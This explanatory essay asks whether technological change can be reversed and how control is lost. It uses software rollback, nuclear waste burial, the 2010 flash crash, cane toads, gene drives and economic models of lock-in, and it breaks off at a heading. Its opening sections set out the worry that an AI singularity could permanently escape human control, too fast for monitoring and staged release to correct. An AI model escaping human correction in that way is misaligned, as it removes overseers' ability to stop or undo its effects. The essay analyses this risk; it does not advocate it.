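# Reversible technological change and irreversible loss of control

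## The question and the terms it uses

Reversibility, applied to technology, is people's ability to stop a change they have made and undo its unwanted effects. An office that dislikes its new accounting program can usually go back to the old one within a month or so, but other changes are much harder to undo. Loss of control means that people can no longer bring about what they intend, whether or not the damage would be easy to repair. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often fear a loss of control that cannot be reversed, which raises a question that also applies to older technologies. When a technology turns out badly, can people still go back, and what would make going back impossible?

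A new tool seldom raises that question by itself. The question usually comes up with a technological transition, a change in which a society comes to rely on a new technology, including the institutions and habits that people build around it. Selling a car doesn't undo the filling stations, traffic law and suburbs too spread out to cross on foot that came with the transition to cars. Calling such a change reversible means that particular people can stop it and undo its unwanted effects at some cost and within some time. The cost and time are part of the claim, because calling a change reversible gives little reassurance if a government would need two centuries and its whole national income to undo it.

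Control is harder to define, partly because engineers and politicians use the word for different things. Operators control a nuclear power plant by physical intervention, while a teacher can control a class, or a party a country, without it. To cover all of these, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it. People in control must also be able to change their goals as they go. Loss of control is the partial or complete loss of this ability by a particular person, a group or humanity.

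Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If automated systems disrupted a city's food supply badly enough, the residents would lose control over whether they ate, even if none of the systems had any aim of its own. Many official bodies and AI companies use narrower definitions, which concern human oversight of AI systems.

Engineering discipline means the practices that keep a system correctable: hazard analysis (working out beforehand what could go wrong), testing, staged release, limited permissions, monitoring, backups and rehearsed recovery. Several of these practices support rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state.

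A singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The mechanism most writers have in mind is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising pace. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965. Some executives now apply the word "singularity" to the present. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, though he also spoke of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. This usage is looser, since people may still be able to steer fast change. Even the strict definition covers only prediction and control. It leaves open whether people could go back afterwards, a question that would be settled in advance if a singularity were irreversible by definition.

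### Two properties, four cases

A technological change can be irreversible, out of control, both, or neither, and there are real examples of each that involve no advanced AI.

| | People can go back | People cannot go back, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **In control** | A staged software release | The sealing of a nuclear waste repository |
| **Out of control** | The stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010 | The spread of cane toads in Australia |

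Software companies often release a new version of a service to a small share of users first, a practice called canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Depending on how the new version performs, engineers either extend it to more users or withdraw it. When a team at Google Cloud finds an error in a new release, or reasonably suspects one, it routinely rolls the release back before investigating. It does this because a fix written in a hurry, while the service is failing, may not work or may make matters worse, and each attempt takes the service further from the last state the team knew to be good.

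So the team can reliably reach its goal, a working service, and can return to the earlier version. Even in this simple case, rollback restores the program but doesn't undo the errors users have already run into, and if the program sent out wrong payments, somebody has to recover the money by other means.

Finland's plan to bury its spent reactor fuel is an example of a step that people take deliberately, with great care, and do not intend to reverse. In October 2026 Posiva, the company that manages the country's nuclear waste, received a licence to operate its facility for encapsulating and burying the fuel at Olkiluoto. It was the first repository for used fuel in the world to receive such a licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva had spent more than forty years planning, developing and building it. The repository,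 Onkalo, is more than 400 metres underground and has room for about 6,500 tonnes of waste, a century's output from Finland's five reactors, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). Posiva must complete commissioning, tests and inspections before disposal can begin, and it has given no opening date.

The plan for an earlier trial run, described in the American Nuclear Society's *Finland begins trial run of Onkalo repository*, shows what sealing involves. Four canisters go into holes 8 metres deep along a 70-metre tunnel, bentonite clay fills the holes and the tunnel, and a concrete plug closes the tunnel. The plan also covered bringing a damaged canister back to the surface, so Posiva has considered reversing the process, at least for a single canister during operation.

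Sealing a nuclear waste repository is irreversible in practice but not in principle. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) describes geological disposal as "in principle always a reversible technology". A later society could dig the waste out even after the containers had failed, but it would need great resolve, a great deal of money and somewhere safe to put the waste. The effort required would grow as the repository approached its final shape. The agency also says that disposal, by definition, implies no intention to retrieve the waste.

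Planners choose that finality because a closed repository is supposed to stay safe without anyone's active presence. Posiva expects the capsules and the surrounding rock to contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years, longer than any institution can credibly promise to guard the site. Leaving the galleries open would keep the waste easier to reach, but it would cost more and could affect safety. The planners give up most of their ability to reverse the decision in order to meet the goal they set, so it is odd to describe this as losing control.

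The flash crash is the opposite case. Nobody sets share prices in an ordinary week, but exchanges and regulators try to keep trading orderly, so that prices bear some relation to what companies are worth. For about twenty minutes on 6 May 2010, they could not keep it orderly. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, gave a Senate subcommittee the chronology two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was about 3.9 per cent below the previous day's close. At 2:47 it was down 9.16 per cent. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. The market had a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large enough fall, but this fall was too small to trigger it.

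Then the index regained 543 points in roughly a minute and a half. It closed down 3.20 per cent, slightly above its level at 2:42, and the penny share finished above $40 again. Schapiro could not yet identify the trigger. Her staff's working hypotheses included that electronic traders who normally stand ready to buy had withdrawn, and that automatic orders had sold shares once their price dropped.

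The fact that a price recovered does not show that anyone could have restored it. The part of the recovery that people clearly decided on came after the close, when the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60 per cent or more away from the last one before the plunge. The cancellations covered 326 securities. The exchanges could do this because their rules already allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and because they had records of what had traded, when and at what price. Most of the damage was therefore reversible, but the cut-off was crude. Someone who had sold at half price kept the loss, and Schapiro acknowledged that the episode had directly harmed investors who traded on the false prices.

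The cane toad was a technology of a sort, a living pesticide. Australia introduced it in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging its sugar cane. Nobody established whether the toads controlled the beetles, because farmers soon took up chemical pesticides, according to the Australian Government's *Threat abatement plan* (2011). The toads spread more than 2,000 kilometres west from their release site in Queensland, at about 10 kilometres a year in the first decades and about 55 a year once they reached the tropics of the Northern Territory. They are poisonous at every stage of life, and native predators that eat them often die. The northern quoll, a small marsupial hunter, disappeared from some areas after they arrived, though no one has linked the toads to the extinction of a whole species.

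Between 1986 and 2009 the Australian government spent about A$20 million on the cane toad problem. More than half went on a search for a biological control, including a modified virus meant to disrupt tadpole development. Funding for that research ended after independent reviewers doubted in 2008 that it would ever work. Volunteers removed toads by hand, which helped in places but did not stop the spread. By 2011 the government had concluded that containing or eradicating cane toads across the country was "not currently possible", and it turned to protecting the native species most at risk.

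There are exceptions at the edges of the toads' range. A decade of work around Port Macquarie, in New South Wales, may have eliminated the toads there, but that population was isolated and lived near the cold limit of the animal's range. Researchers led by Curtin University predicted that toads would reach the Pilbara, in Western Australia, by 2041 if nobody intervened. Removing them once established would be "virtually impossible" and cost billions, according to Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions*. Stopping them on the way looks much cheaper. The only water along the dry route is in artificial cattle watering points, and ranchers could replace the open dams with tanks and troughs that toads cannot get into. People may thus still be able to stop part of a change even though they cannot undo its existing effects.

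Unlike a bad software release, the toads breed. Engineers can remove the source of the trouble by withdrawing a faulty program, but in Queensland every season of delay added more toads and more ground to search. A determined effort in the first weeks after the toads' release could presumably have collected them all. At some later date that became impossible, and no one noted when. Such a moment is a point of no return, after which no available action restores what people have lost, whether or not anyone notices at the time.

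### The cell in dispute

The argument about AI is over whether it could put humanity in the table's last cell, where people have lost control and cannot regain it, and whether good practice can prevent this.

The toads are a limited guide to what that would mean. Australia failed to keep a pest out of its landscape but kept every other power it had, including the power to fund research and defend the Pilbara. The outcome that people fear from AI is a loss of the general ability to set goals and reach them, which any recovery would also require. At the extreme, it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. Much smaller losses are also possible. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some degree of control through AI far below superintelligence, the hypothetical level at which machines far surpass human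 intellect, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. A loss of that kind might be comparable to the flash crash.

People who accept all four examples could still make either of two opposed arguments. The first is that technological change, including AI, stays reversible as long as people maintain their engineering discipline by releasing systems in stages, monitoring them, limiting what each may do and keeping an earlier state to return to. The second is that an AI singularity would permanently escape control because the systems would improve too fast for people to follow or for these practices to correct, and by the time anyone wanted to go back, nobody would have the power to do so.

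## What it takes to reverse a technology

Both arguments depend on what people would have to do to reverse a change. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, treats the two parts of the definition already given as separate conditions. People must be able to stop a technology's further development and deployment, and also to undo its unwanted outcomes. A government that closes a pesticide factory but cannot clean up the river downstream meets only the first condition.

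Jan Peter Bergen, a philosopher of technology, starts from his colleague Ibo van de Poel's idea that putting a new technology into use is an experiment on society. Laboratory tests cannot show how a technology will behave over decades, in combination with everything else people do, so some of its hazards appear only after people depend on it. Those who introduce a technology therefore have to be prepared to learn that its use should end.

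The unwanted outcomes need not be physical. Bergen counts agencies, rules and shared beliefs as parts of a technology, along with its machines, so undoing nuclear power could mean breaking up a secretive ministry as well as dismantling a reactor. Both conditions also concern what people can do, not only the device, so the same reactor design may be easy to abandon in one country and very hard in another.

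### Burying nuclear waste

Geological disposal, the method Finland has chosen for its spent fuel, is a demanding test because its planners have already tried to allow for changes of course. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defines reversibility as the ability in principle to change or reverse decisions made while building up a disposal system step by step. A government reverses a decision, for example, when it abandons a site after disappointing drilling results. The agency defines retrievability as the ability in principle to recover waste once it is in the repository, which would include hauling a canister back out of its hole.

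As Bergen points out, the agency means both to apply only until the final closure of the repository, perhaps a century after the first waste goes in, and both get harder over that time. The agency supports them anyway because later generations might want the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel, or might find a way to make the waste less harmful. The repository might also perform worse than its designers expected, or public attitudes might change. Yannick Barthe, a French sociologist, objected that these reasons fit badly with an ability that shrinks over time, because a method for destroying the waste could take a very long time to develop and predictions about a repository get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

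Bergen also looks beyond the single repository and asks whether an authorised body could reasonably switch from burial to another technology if problems arose. He concludes that in the United States this would be difficult at best. A committee of the National Research Council recommended burial in 1957, "without concern for its recovery". The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed a site at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970 and dropped it two years later, after critics pointed to old oil and gas boreholes there. In the 1970s officials also considered sending the waste into space, putting it under the seabed or ice sheets, and transmuting it into other elements, but burial kept its long lead in research and institutional support. Congress wrote burial into law in 1982 and in 1987 confined the search to Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The Obama administration gave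 up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, but burial remained the official policy. The country had become committed to a technology it had never managed to use for civilian waste, an extreme case of path dependence, in which past choices narrow later ones.

As an alternative to burial, the commission proposed keeping the waste in surface stores, which would be easier to reverse because people could still get at the waste. Opponents defeated the plan in 1975, partly because they feared that the temporary stores would turn into cheap permanent ones. They thought people could move the waste later but doubted that anyone would.

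Bergen concedes that nobody can prove what officials would do if a better method existed, and switching to a method that doesn't exist is trivially impossible. His evidence is that commitment to burial survived every setback and that neglect of alternatives helps explain why so few exist. This makes a strong case about the United States. He suspects the same is true of other countries, but only because they also prefer burial and have no more alternatives than the United States does.

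On undoing the outcomes, Bergen starts from the fact that nobody can go back in time. He ranks four substitutes by how close they come to it:

1. Remediation: people remove the source of the problem and let the surrounding system recover largely through its own workings.
2. Reconstruction: people remove the source and actively rebuild the earlier state.
3. Containment: people leave the source in place and shield potential victims from it.
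4. Compensation: people pay or otherwise make amends to those who suffer the harm.

Bergen thinks designers should exhaust each option before they fall back on the next. He classes burying radioactive waste as containment rather than remediation because, although decay eventually removes the danger, it takes far longer than any organised human effort has ever lasted. He thinks partitioning and transmutation is a realistic and better option. This process separates out long-lived elements and converts them into shorter-lived ones, which could in theory cut the waste's hazardous lifetime to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. But by the time it is available on a large scale, operators may have closed the repositories, and waste set in glass or concrete would be hard to process even if somebody dug it up.

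Bergen finds that geological disposal is, for now, "practically irreversible". He grants that perfect containment could be as safe as destroying the waste, but says it would still be less reversible. He also sees a drawback to transmutation, which needs large, expensive plants that a country might find as hard to abandon as burial. A step that makes harm easier to undo can therefore make the technology harder to stop, which he calls the reversibility paradox.

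His case is also ambiguous. The waste comes from reactors and exists whether or not anyone buries it, so a country that gives up on burial can return to surface storage but not to having no waste. Whether burial counts as reversible therefore depends largely on which of those two states people mean by "going back."

### Taking a technology out of its surroundings

A technology also becomes harder to reverse when other things come to depend on it. Kornwachs (2021), in *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?*, calls a technology weakly reversible if people can replace it, or parts of it, with something that works as well or better, and can dispose of the old parts at tolerable expense. It is strongly reversible if they can switch it off, take it apart and dispose of it without seriously impairing the larger system that contained it. An aircraft's autopilot is strongly reversible because the pilot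 can switch it off and fly by hand, but a fighter jet's power-assisted controls are not, because the pilot could not steer without them.

Klaus Kornwachs, a German philosopher of technology, classifies ways of reversing a technology in a grid. The four rows show whether people take back a component, a subsystem, the "organisational envelope" or the whole technology. The six columns show whether a new or an existing technology takes over the job, and whether people only switch the old one off, also dismantle it, or dismantle it and dispose of the remains. In his scheme, reversibility increases towards the corner where people can dispose of the whole technology and need nothing new to replace it.

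The organisational envelope is everything else that has to work for a device to work. A refrigerator's envelope is small, and Kornwachs gives the example of somebody having to pay the electricity bill. A car's is much larger, and includes the filling stations and traffic law already mentioned. Workers can take down an overhead power line easily, but have more trouble with an underground one. Removing a wind turbine is probably easier than restoring a valley that a dam has flooded. Kornwachs's extreme case is the internet, which can survive many local failures but now carries so much of the world's communication that he finds withdrawing it unthinkable.

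Kornwachs also lists technologies whose effects outlast their use. Clearing the world's landmines would take about 500 years at the pace of the late 1990s. Toxic waste dumps can still do harm after about 1,000 years if nobody treats them. Removing the mines or the waste only prevents further harm, and the same is true of switching off an AI agent that has already acted.

He wants engineers to consider reversibility alongside established values such as safety and economy, and to plan for removal from the start. For example, a factory that has a machine for fitting parts should also have one for removing them. He suggests that people should in principle be able to switch off any automatic system and take over from it, and he sees business models designed to make AI systems indispensable as part of the problem.

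### A definition in five parts

Kornwachs relies on words like "tolerable" and "acceptable" without specifying whose budget they refer to. Bergen leaves open who has to stop and undo a technology. He writes that an authorised body may suit nuclear waste, but he doubts that one would suit genetically modified seeds, which no central authority manages. A complete claim that a change is reversible therefore includes the cost, the time needed, what people would restore, who would restore it, and the probability that they would succeed.

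The five parts fit into one expression. Let R(S, A, C, T) be the probability that an agent A, starting now, restores a state S at a cost of no more than C and within a time T. Reversibility is then a matter of degree, and calling a change reversible means claiming that R is high for a particular S, A, C and T. Allowing more money or time can never lower R, but starting later can, as the spread of Australia's cane toads showed.

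For a repository like Finland's, suppose S is "this damaged canister is back at the surface" and A is the operating company while the tunnel is still open. The plan for the Finnish trial run covered that task, so R is presumably high, at a cost the company can bear. If S is "all the waste is back at the surface" and work starts fifty years after closure, the job becomes a major mining project. A rich state could probably do it, but a small company could not. For a poor society that has lost the records, R is close to zero. If S is "the spent fuel no longer exists", nobody alive today can do it at any price. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the repository and still disagree about whether it is reversible.

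The probability R is the chance that people try to go back once things have gone wrong, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. Both of Bergen's conditions concern the ability to succeed, while the opponents of surface storage worried that nobody would try. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that they could retrieve the waste, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that a government would pay for it, R is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent.

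### Knowledge, equipment, use and damage

What it takes to reverse a technology depends most on what people want to restore, because they can get rid of it in one respect but not in another. They may stop using it but keep the equipment, or scrap the equipment but still know how to rebuild it. The damage it caused may remain even after the use, the equipment and the knowledge are gone.

| | Knowledge | Equipment | Use | Damage |
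|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear power after 1980** | Remained | Reactors remained | Growth stopped, operation continued | Waste remained |
| **Ozone-depleting chemicals** | Remains | Largely replaced | Almost ended | Ozone layer recovers over decades |
| **Nuclear weapons, if a state disarmed** | Would fade in part | Would be gone | Would end | Past harm would remain |
| **A self-spreading gene drive after release** | Remains | Reproduces in the wild | Continues without people | May outlast the drive |

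Bergen compares the differing histories of nuclear power in three countries, mostly from 1945 to 1980, and judges India's programme largely irreversible. The physicist Homi Bhabha proposed in 1954 that heavy-water reactors would produce plutonium to fuel fast breeder reactors, which would lead to reactors running on thorium, a fuel India has in much larger quantities than uranium. The department in charge reported directly to the prime minister. Secrecy kept facts from the programme's critics, and outsiders had few opportunities to intervene. Yet nuclear plants supplied only about 4 per cent of India's electricity around 2012, so the programme seems to have been hard to stop because of who controlled it, not because the country needed the power.

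In France, engineers changed the reactor design but kept the rest of the nuclear programme. The first French reactors were a gas-cooled design that suited the state's atomic energy commission, which wanted plutonium for weapons. Électricité de France, the state electricity company, argued that the programme should aim for a competitive price per kilowatt-hour. By the end of the 1960s it had made the American pressurised-water reactor the favoured design. Bergen counts this as a partial reversal. France still reprocessed fuel for both civil and military purposes, and he thinks the change may have contributed to the programme's success. Nuclear plants eventually supplied more than three quarters of the country's electricity, which presumably made nuclear power as a whole much harder to give up.

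Of the three, only the United States stopped expanding nuclear power. Environmental law let opponents challenge reactors in court, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, whose duties to promote and regulate nuclear power had conflicted. Safety rules became stricter and costs rose. Private companies lost interest, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 confirmed their doubts. But the industry, its regulator and the waste all remained, and in the early 2010s 104 reactors still supplied about 19 per cent of American electricity. The halt was also temporary. Construction of two reactors began in Georgia in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024.

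Bergen left out Germany and Italy, which gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima and Chernobyl disasters respectively. He considered those events too exceptional to show how stopping becomes difficult, and neither country had really developed its own reactors. But the omission matters for testing the conditions, because Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, so a rich industrial state can stop, at least after a shock. Germany still has to find a permanent site for its most radioactive waste.

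Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are a better example of reversing a technology. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. Industry found substitutes for most uses. In Kornwachs's terms this is a weak reversal, because companies replaced a component and kept the function. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well.

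The damage takes much longer to undo, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. The World Meteorological Organization and its partners (2022), in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their policies. Bergen calls this remediation, because people removed the source and the ozone layer then recovers naturally. That recovery does not undo the harm to people who developed skin cancer in the meantime. The ban has also needed monitoring, because people still know how to make the gases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

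With nuclear weapons, people want to make disarmament itself irreversible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) starts from a spectrum that other researchers proposed in 2011. It ranges from a state dismantling its warheads but keeping everything else, including the components, to a state giving up the means of production too. Nick Ritchie, a nuclear politics researcher at the University of York, extends the spectrum to limits on civil nuclear power, because a country with reactors and fuel plants could rearm more easily. He accepts that no process can guarantee permanent disarmament, since a state that was determined enough could probably rearm. He therefore prefers to ask whether disarmament is adequately irreversible, and he considers a state's intentions as well as its capacity.

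Ritchie's main argument is that a nuclear arsenal does not last without upkeep. Governments have to pay for it, laboratories have to train recruits, and engineers have to refurbish old warheads. If this work stops, the system decays and becomes harder to rebuild. Disarmament would mean unmaking the materials, the skills, the institutions and the meanings that people attach to the weapons, such as the belief that they make a country safe. He calls his analysis speculative because no long-established nuclear power has disarmed. South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them, comes closest.

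In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could lose the knowledge as well. The usual view is that nobody can uninvent the bomb, since the physics is in textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that the work also depends on tacit knowledge, the judgement and skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still needed until 1949 to test one. British scientists who had worked on the American project did not have a bomb of their own until 1952. If designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, because a later programme would have to redo much of the work.

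The historical delays are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to build the plants that made their plutonium, so they spent part of the time on industrial work rather than on learning to design a bomb. A state that rearmed would also know from the start that the bomb works. But the argument still holds if the knowledge doesn't vanish, because if rearming takes eight years instead of one, other countries have seven more years to notice and respond.

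Gene drives are the hardest of these cases. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to well over half of an animal's offspring, sometimes nearly all, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms its carriers. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression in caged Anopheles gambiae mosquitoes* (2018), Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues tested one that makes females sterile. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito in the cages carried it, and the populations collapsed. Such work aims to control malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

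Closing the laboratory would not stop a gene drive after its release, because each modified mosquito would carry a working copy and spread it by breeding. Kornwachs notes that people usually cannot recapture genetically modified organisms after a release. A gene drive is also built to spread where an ordinary modification might die out.

In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, Esvelt and colleagues (2014) proposed reversing a gene drive's change by releasing a second drive that would spread through the same population and overwrite it. This would leave engineered DNA behind, and they cautioned that it might not undo ecological changes that had already happened. The second drive would also be another self-spreading release that could itself go wrong. Esvelt later helped design drives that stop spreading after some generations, which would let people limit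 the spread in advance.

### What reversibility is worth

Being able to go back is valuable even to people who don't mind taking risks. Two economics papers from 1974 showed why. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a natural area. Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, treated investment more generally and counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduces, for a long time, the choices open later. People who expect to learn more can easily overlook that such a decision will keep them from acting on what they learn. Someone who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will therefore take irreversible steps too often.

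Suppose a town can put up a building now. In the first period the building yields 1. In the second it yields either 10 or a loss of 12, with equal chance, and the town learns which at the start of that period. The expected values are:

- Build now, with no way to remove the building: 1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = 0.
- Wait, and build only if the news is good: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- Build now, and remove the building at no cost if the news is bad: 1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 6.

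Waiting beats the permanent building by 5, even though the town cares only about the average result. Economists call this gain an option value because it comes from keeping a choice open. The removable building does slightly better than waiting because the town collects the first 1 before the news arrives.

Removal is rarely free or certain to work. If removal costs c, the removable building is worth 6 − c/2, which beats waiting only if c is below 2. If removal is free but works with probability q, the building is worth 6q, and the town should wait unless q is above five sixths. If q is the 27 per cent from the waste example, the building is worth only about 1.6. So a project being reversible in theory is not enough reason to start it now.

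The comparison also assumes that the town gets the news whether or not it builds. In Van de Poel's social experiments, people would miss much of the news if they waited, because they learn about some hazards only by using the technology. If the town learned nothing by waiting, it would face an average loss of 1 from building in the second period, so it would never build, and waiting would be worth 0. The removable building would still be worth 6.

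Making a technology easier to remove may make it less useful. Bergen observes that a technology works partly because stable routines, rules and equipment develop around it, and that the same stability makes it hard to reverse. He concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable, and he leaves open how much reversibility people should give up for other things they want.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, adds that acting and waiting often both have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases can stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to cut them, which is a reason to wait. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when patients die while regulators ask for another trial of a drug that works. In the town's case, if waiting causes a permanent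 loss of L, it is worth 5 − L, and once L is greater than 5 even the permanent building is the better choice. The building that the town can remove for free is worth 6 however large L is, so Sunstein's point weakens the case for a general rule of waiting and strengthens the case for keeping the ability to go back.

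## How a change that could be reversed becomes locked in

The American commitment to burying nuclear waste hardened over decades, and no single decision explains it. Many technologies become hard to give up in this way, which economists call lock-in. People could still switch to an alternative, but past choices have made switching too costly or too hard to coordinate. In the 1980s, the Stanford economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur explained how a technology becomes locked in.

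In 1985, David used the typewriter keyboard as his example. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys so that his machine's type bars would jam less often, which put QWERTY at the start of the top row. The keyboard stayed in use after that kind of machine was abandoned soon afterwards. According to David, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had.

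David named three conditions for this kind of persistence, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates them with railways. First, the parts of the system have to fit together, so a company replacing worn track must match the width of its existing wheels. Second, the system is worth more to each company when others use it too, because trains can run onto a neighbour's line. Third, the equipment lasts for decades and has little value for any other purpose. The most common width, 4 feet 8½ inches, is the one George Stephenson knew from coal tramways near Newcastle and used for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers have usually favoured a wider track. None of the original equipment remains in use, yet more than half of the world's railway routes still use his width.

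David later described the process in terms of small irreversibilities, decisions whose effects take money or effort to undo. Bergen, who used this idea to explain the American commitment to burial, stresses that these obstacles reinforce one another when they are linked. A railway that wanted wider track would also need new wheels and perhaps wider tunnels, and it would lose its through traffic unless its neighbours changed as well. The company might be able to afford any one of these changes, but none is much use without the others.

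### Arthur's model of adoption

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) reduces lock-in to a model simple enough to work through by hand. The model went against the economics of the day, and the paper took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the international research institute near Vienna that first issued it.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, and keep whatever they choose. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. But each technology also becomes more valuable with every person who has already chosen it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Let a be the number of people who have chosen A so far, and b the number who have chosen B. With simple figures, the next person gets:

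| | From technology A | From technology B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type R** | 10 + a | 8 + b |
| **Type S** | 8 + a | 10 + b |

A newcomer of type S compares 8 + a with 10 + b, and so chooses A once A's lead, a − b, is greater than 2. From then on, newcomers of both types choose A, which increases its lead, so B never gets another user. If the first five arrivals are R, S, R, R and R, A leads by 3 and is locked in, whereas S, R, S, S and S would lock in B.

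Nobody could predict the winner from the two types and their preferences alone. Until one side wins, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses, and it takes nine arrivals on average to reach 3 in either direction. Puffert gives figures from the version Arthur published in 1989, in which ten users add as much value as one does here. The lead then has to pass 20, which takes about 440 arrivals on average, but one technology still ends up with all the new users. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that become more expensive as more people adopt them, such as hydroelectric power, for which builders use up the best dam sites first. For these technologies, a lead corrects itself, and the market settles into a predictable split.

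Going back also gets more expensive with every arrival. When A leads by d users, a newcomer of type S gets d − 2 more from A than from B, so a government would have to pay this person slightly more than d − 2 to choose B. That is 3 when the lead is 5 and 98 when the lead is 100. To end the lock-in, the government would have to bring the lead back to 2. From a lead of 5, it would have to win over three people of type S in a row, for 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. From a lead of 100, it would need 98 of them in a row, for about 4,850, and would have to pay any R who arrived in the meantime 4 more than an S. Arthur concluded that small subsidies achieve nothing once a technology has locked in, while large ones may drive out the dominant technology and lock in the other. A government with a clear favourite should therefore act at the outset.

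### Whether lock-in is a mistake

In the model so far, neither technology is better for everyone, so an outsider has little reason to care which one wins. Arthur also worked out a case where it does matter. Everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time, so nobody ever adopts B. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19 to the next user, whereas B would have been worth 31 if those 90 had chosen it instead.

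The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that real people look ahead. An owner of B who foresaw its improvement could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. On Arthur's figures, the owner would have to give early buyers a total of about 63, because the value of A stays at 10 while nobody uses it and B reaches that value after twenty sales. An owner who waited until 90 people had chosen A would need about 380.

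Liebowitz and Margolis reasoned that if nobody corrects a bad lock-in, either the remedy costs more than it is worth or nobody could have seen the problem in time, so nobody has made an error they could have corrected. They doubted that anyone had documented a case in which people could have foreseen such a lock-in and profitably escaped it, but didn't.

Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the evidence about keyboards. David had cited experiments that showed large gains from a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. They found those experiments dubious and cited studies that put the gain at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, puts it nearer 10 per cent. Even so, Puffert accepts their claim that retraining typists would cost more than it would save, though he adds that they never answered David's point about who taught typing. QWERTY is therefore fair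 evidence that early accidents can settle a standard for a century, but it does little to show that the standard is costly. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, points out that critics have also disputed the facts of other favourite examples, including the victory of VHS over Betamax video recorders. David himself came to distinguish path dependence from inefficient lock-in, as he explains in *Path dependence* (2007).

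The small coal wagons on Britain's railways are a better example of a costly lock-in. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915, yet they stayed in service until the middle of the century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the wagons were soon being withdrawn. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that changing the law also had a cost, which Scott did not estimate.

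Their objection is a good reason not to assume that a locked-in technology is a mistake, since the people who live with it may be right to leave it alone. But if people learn in forty years that a technology is harmful, abandoning it will cost just as much whether or not adopting it was sensible. The objection is also strongest where people can foresee a technology's effects, which is hardest when the technology is new.

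### Collingridge's dilemma

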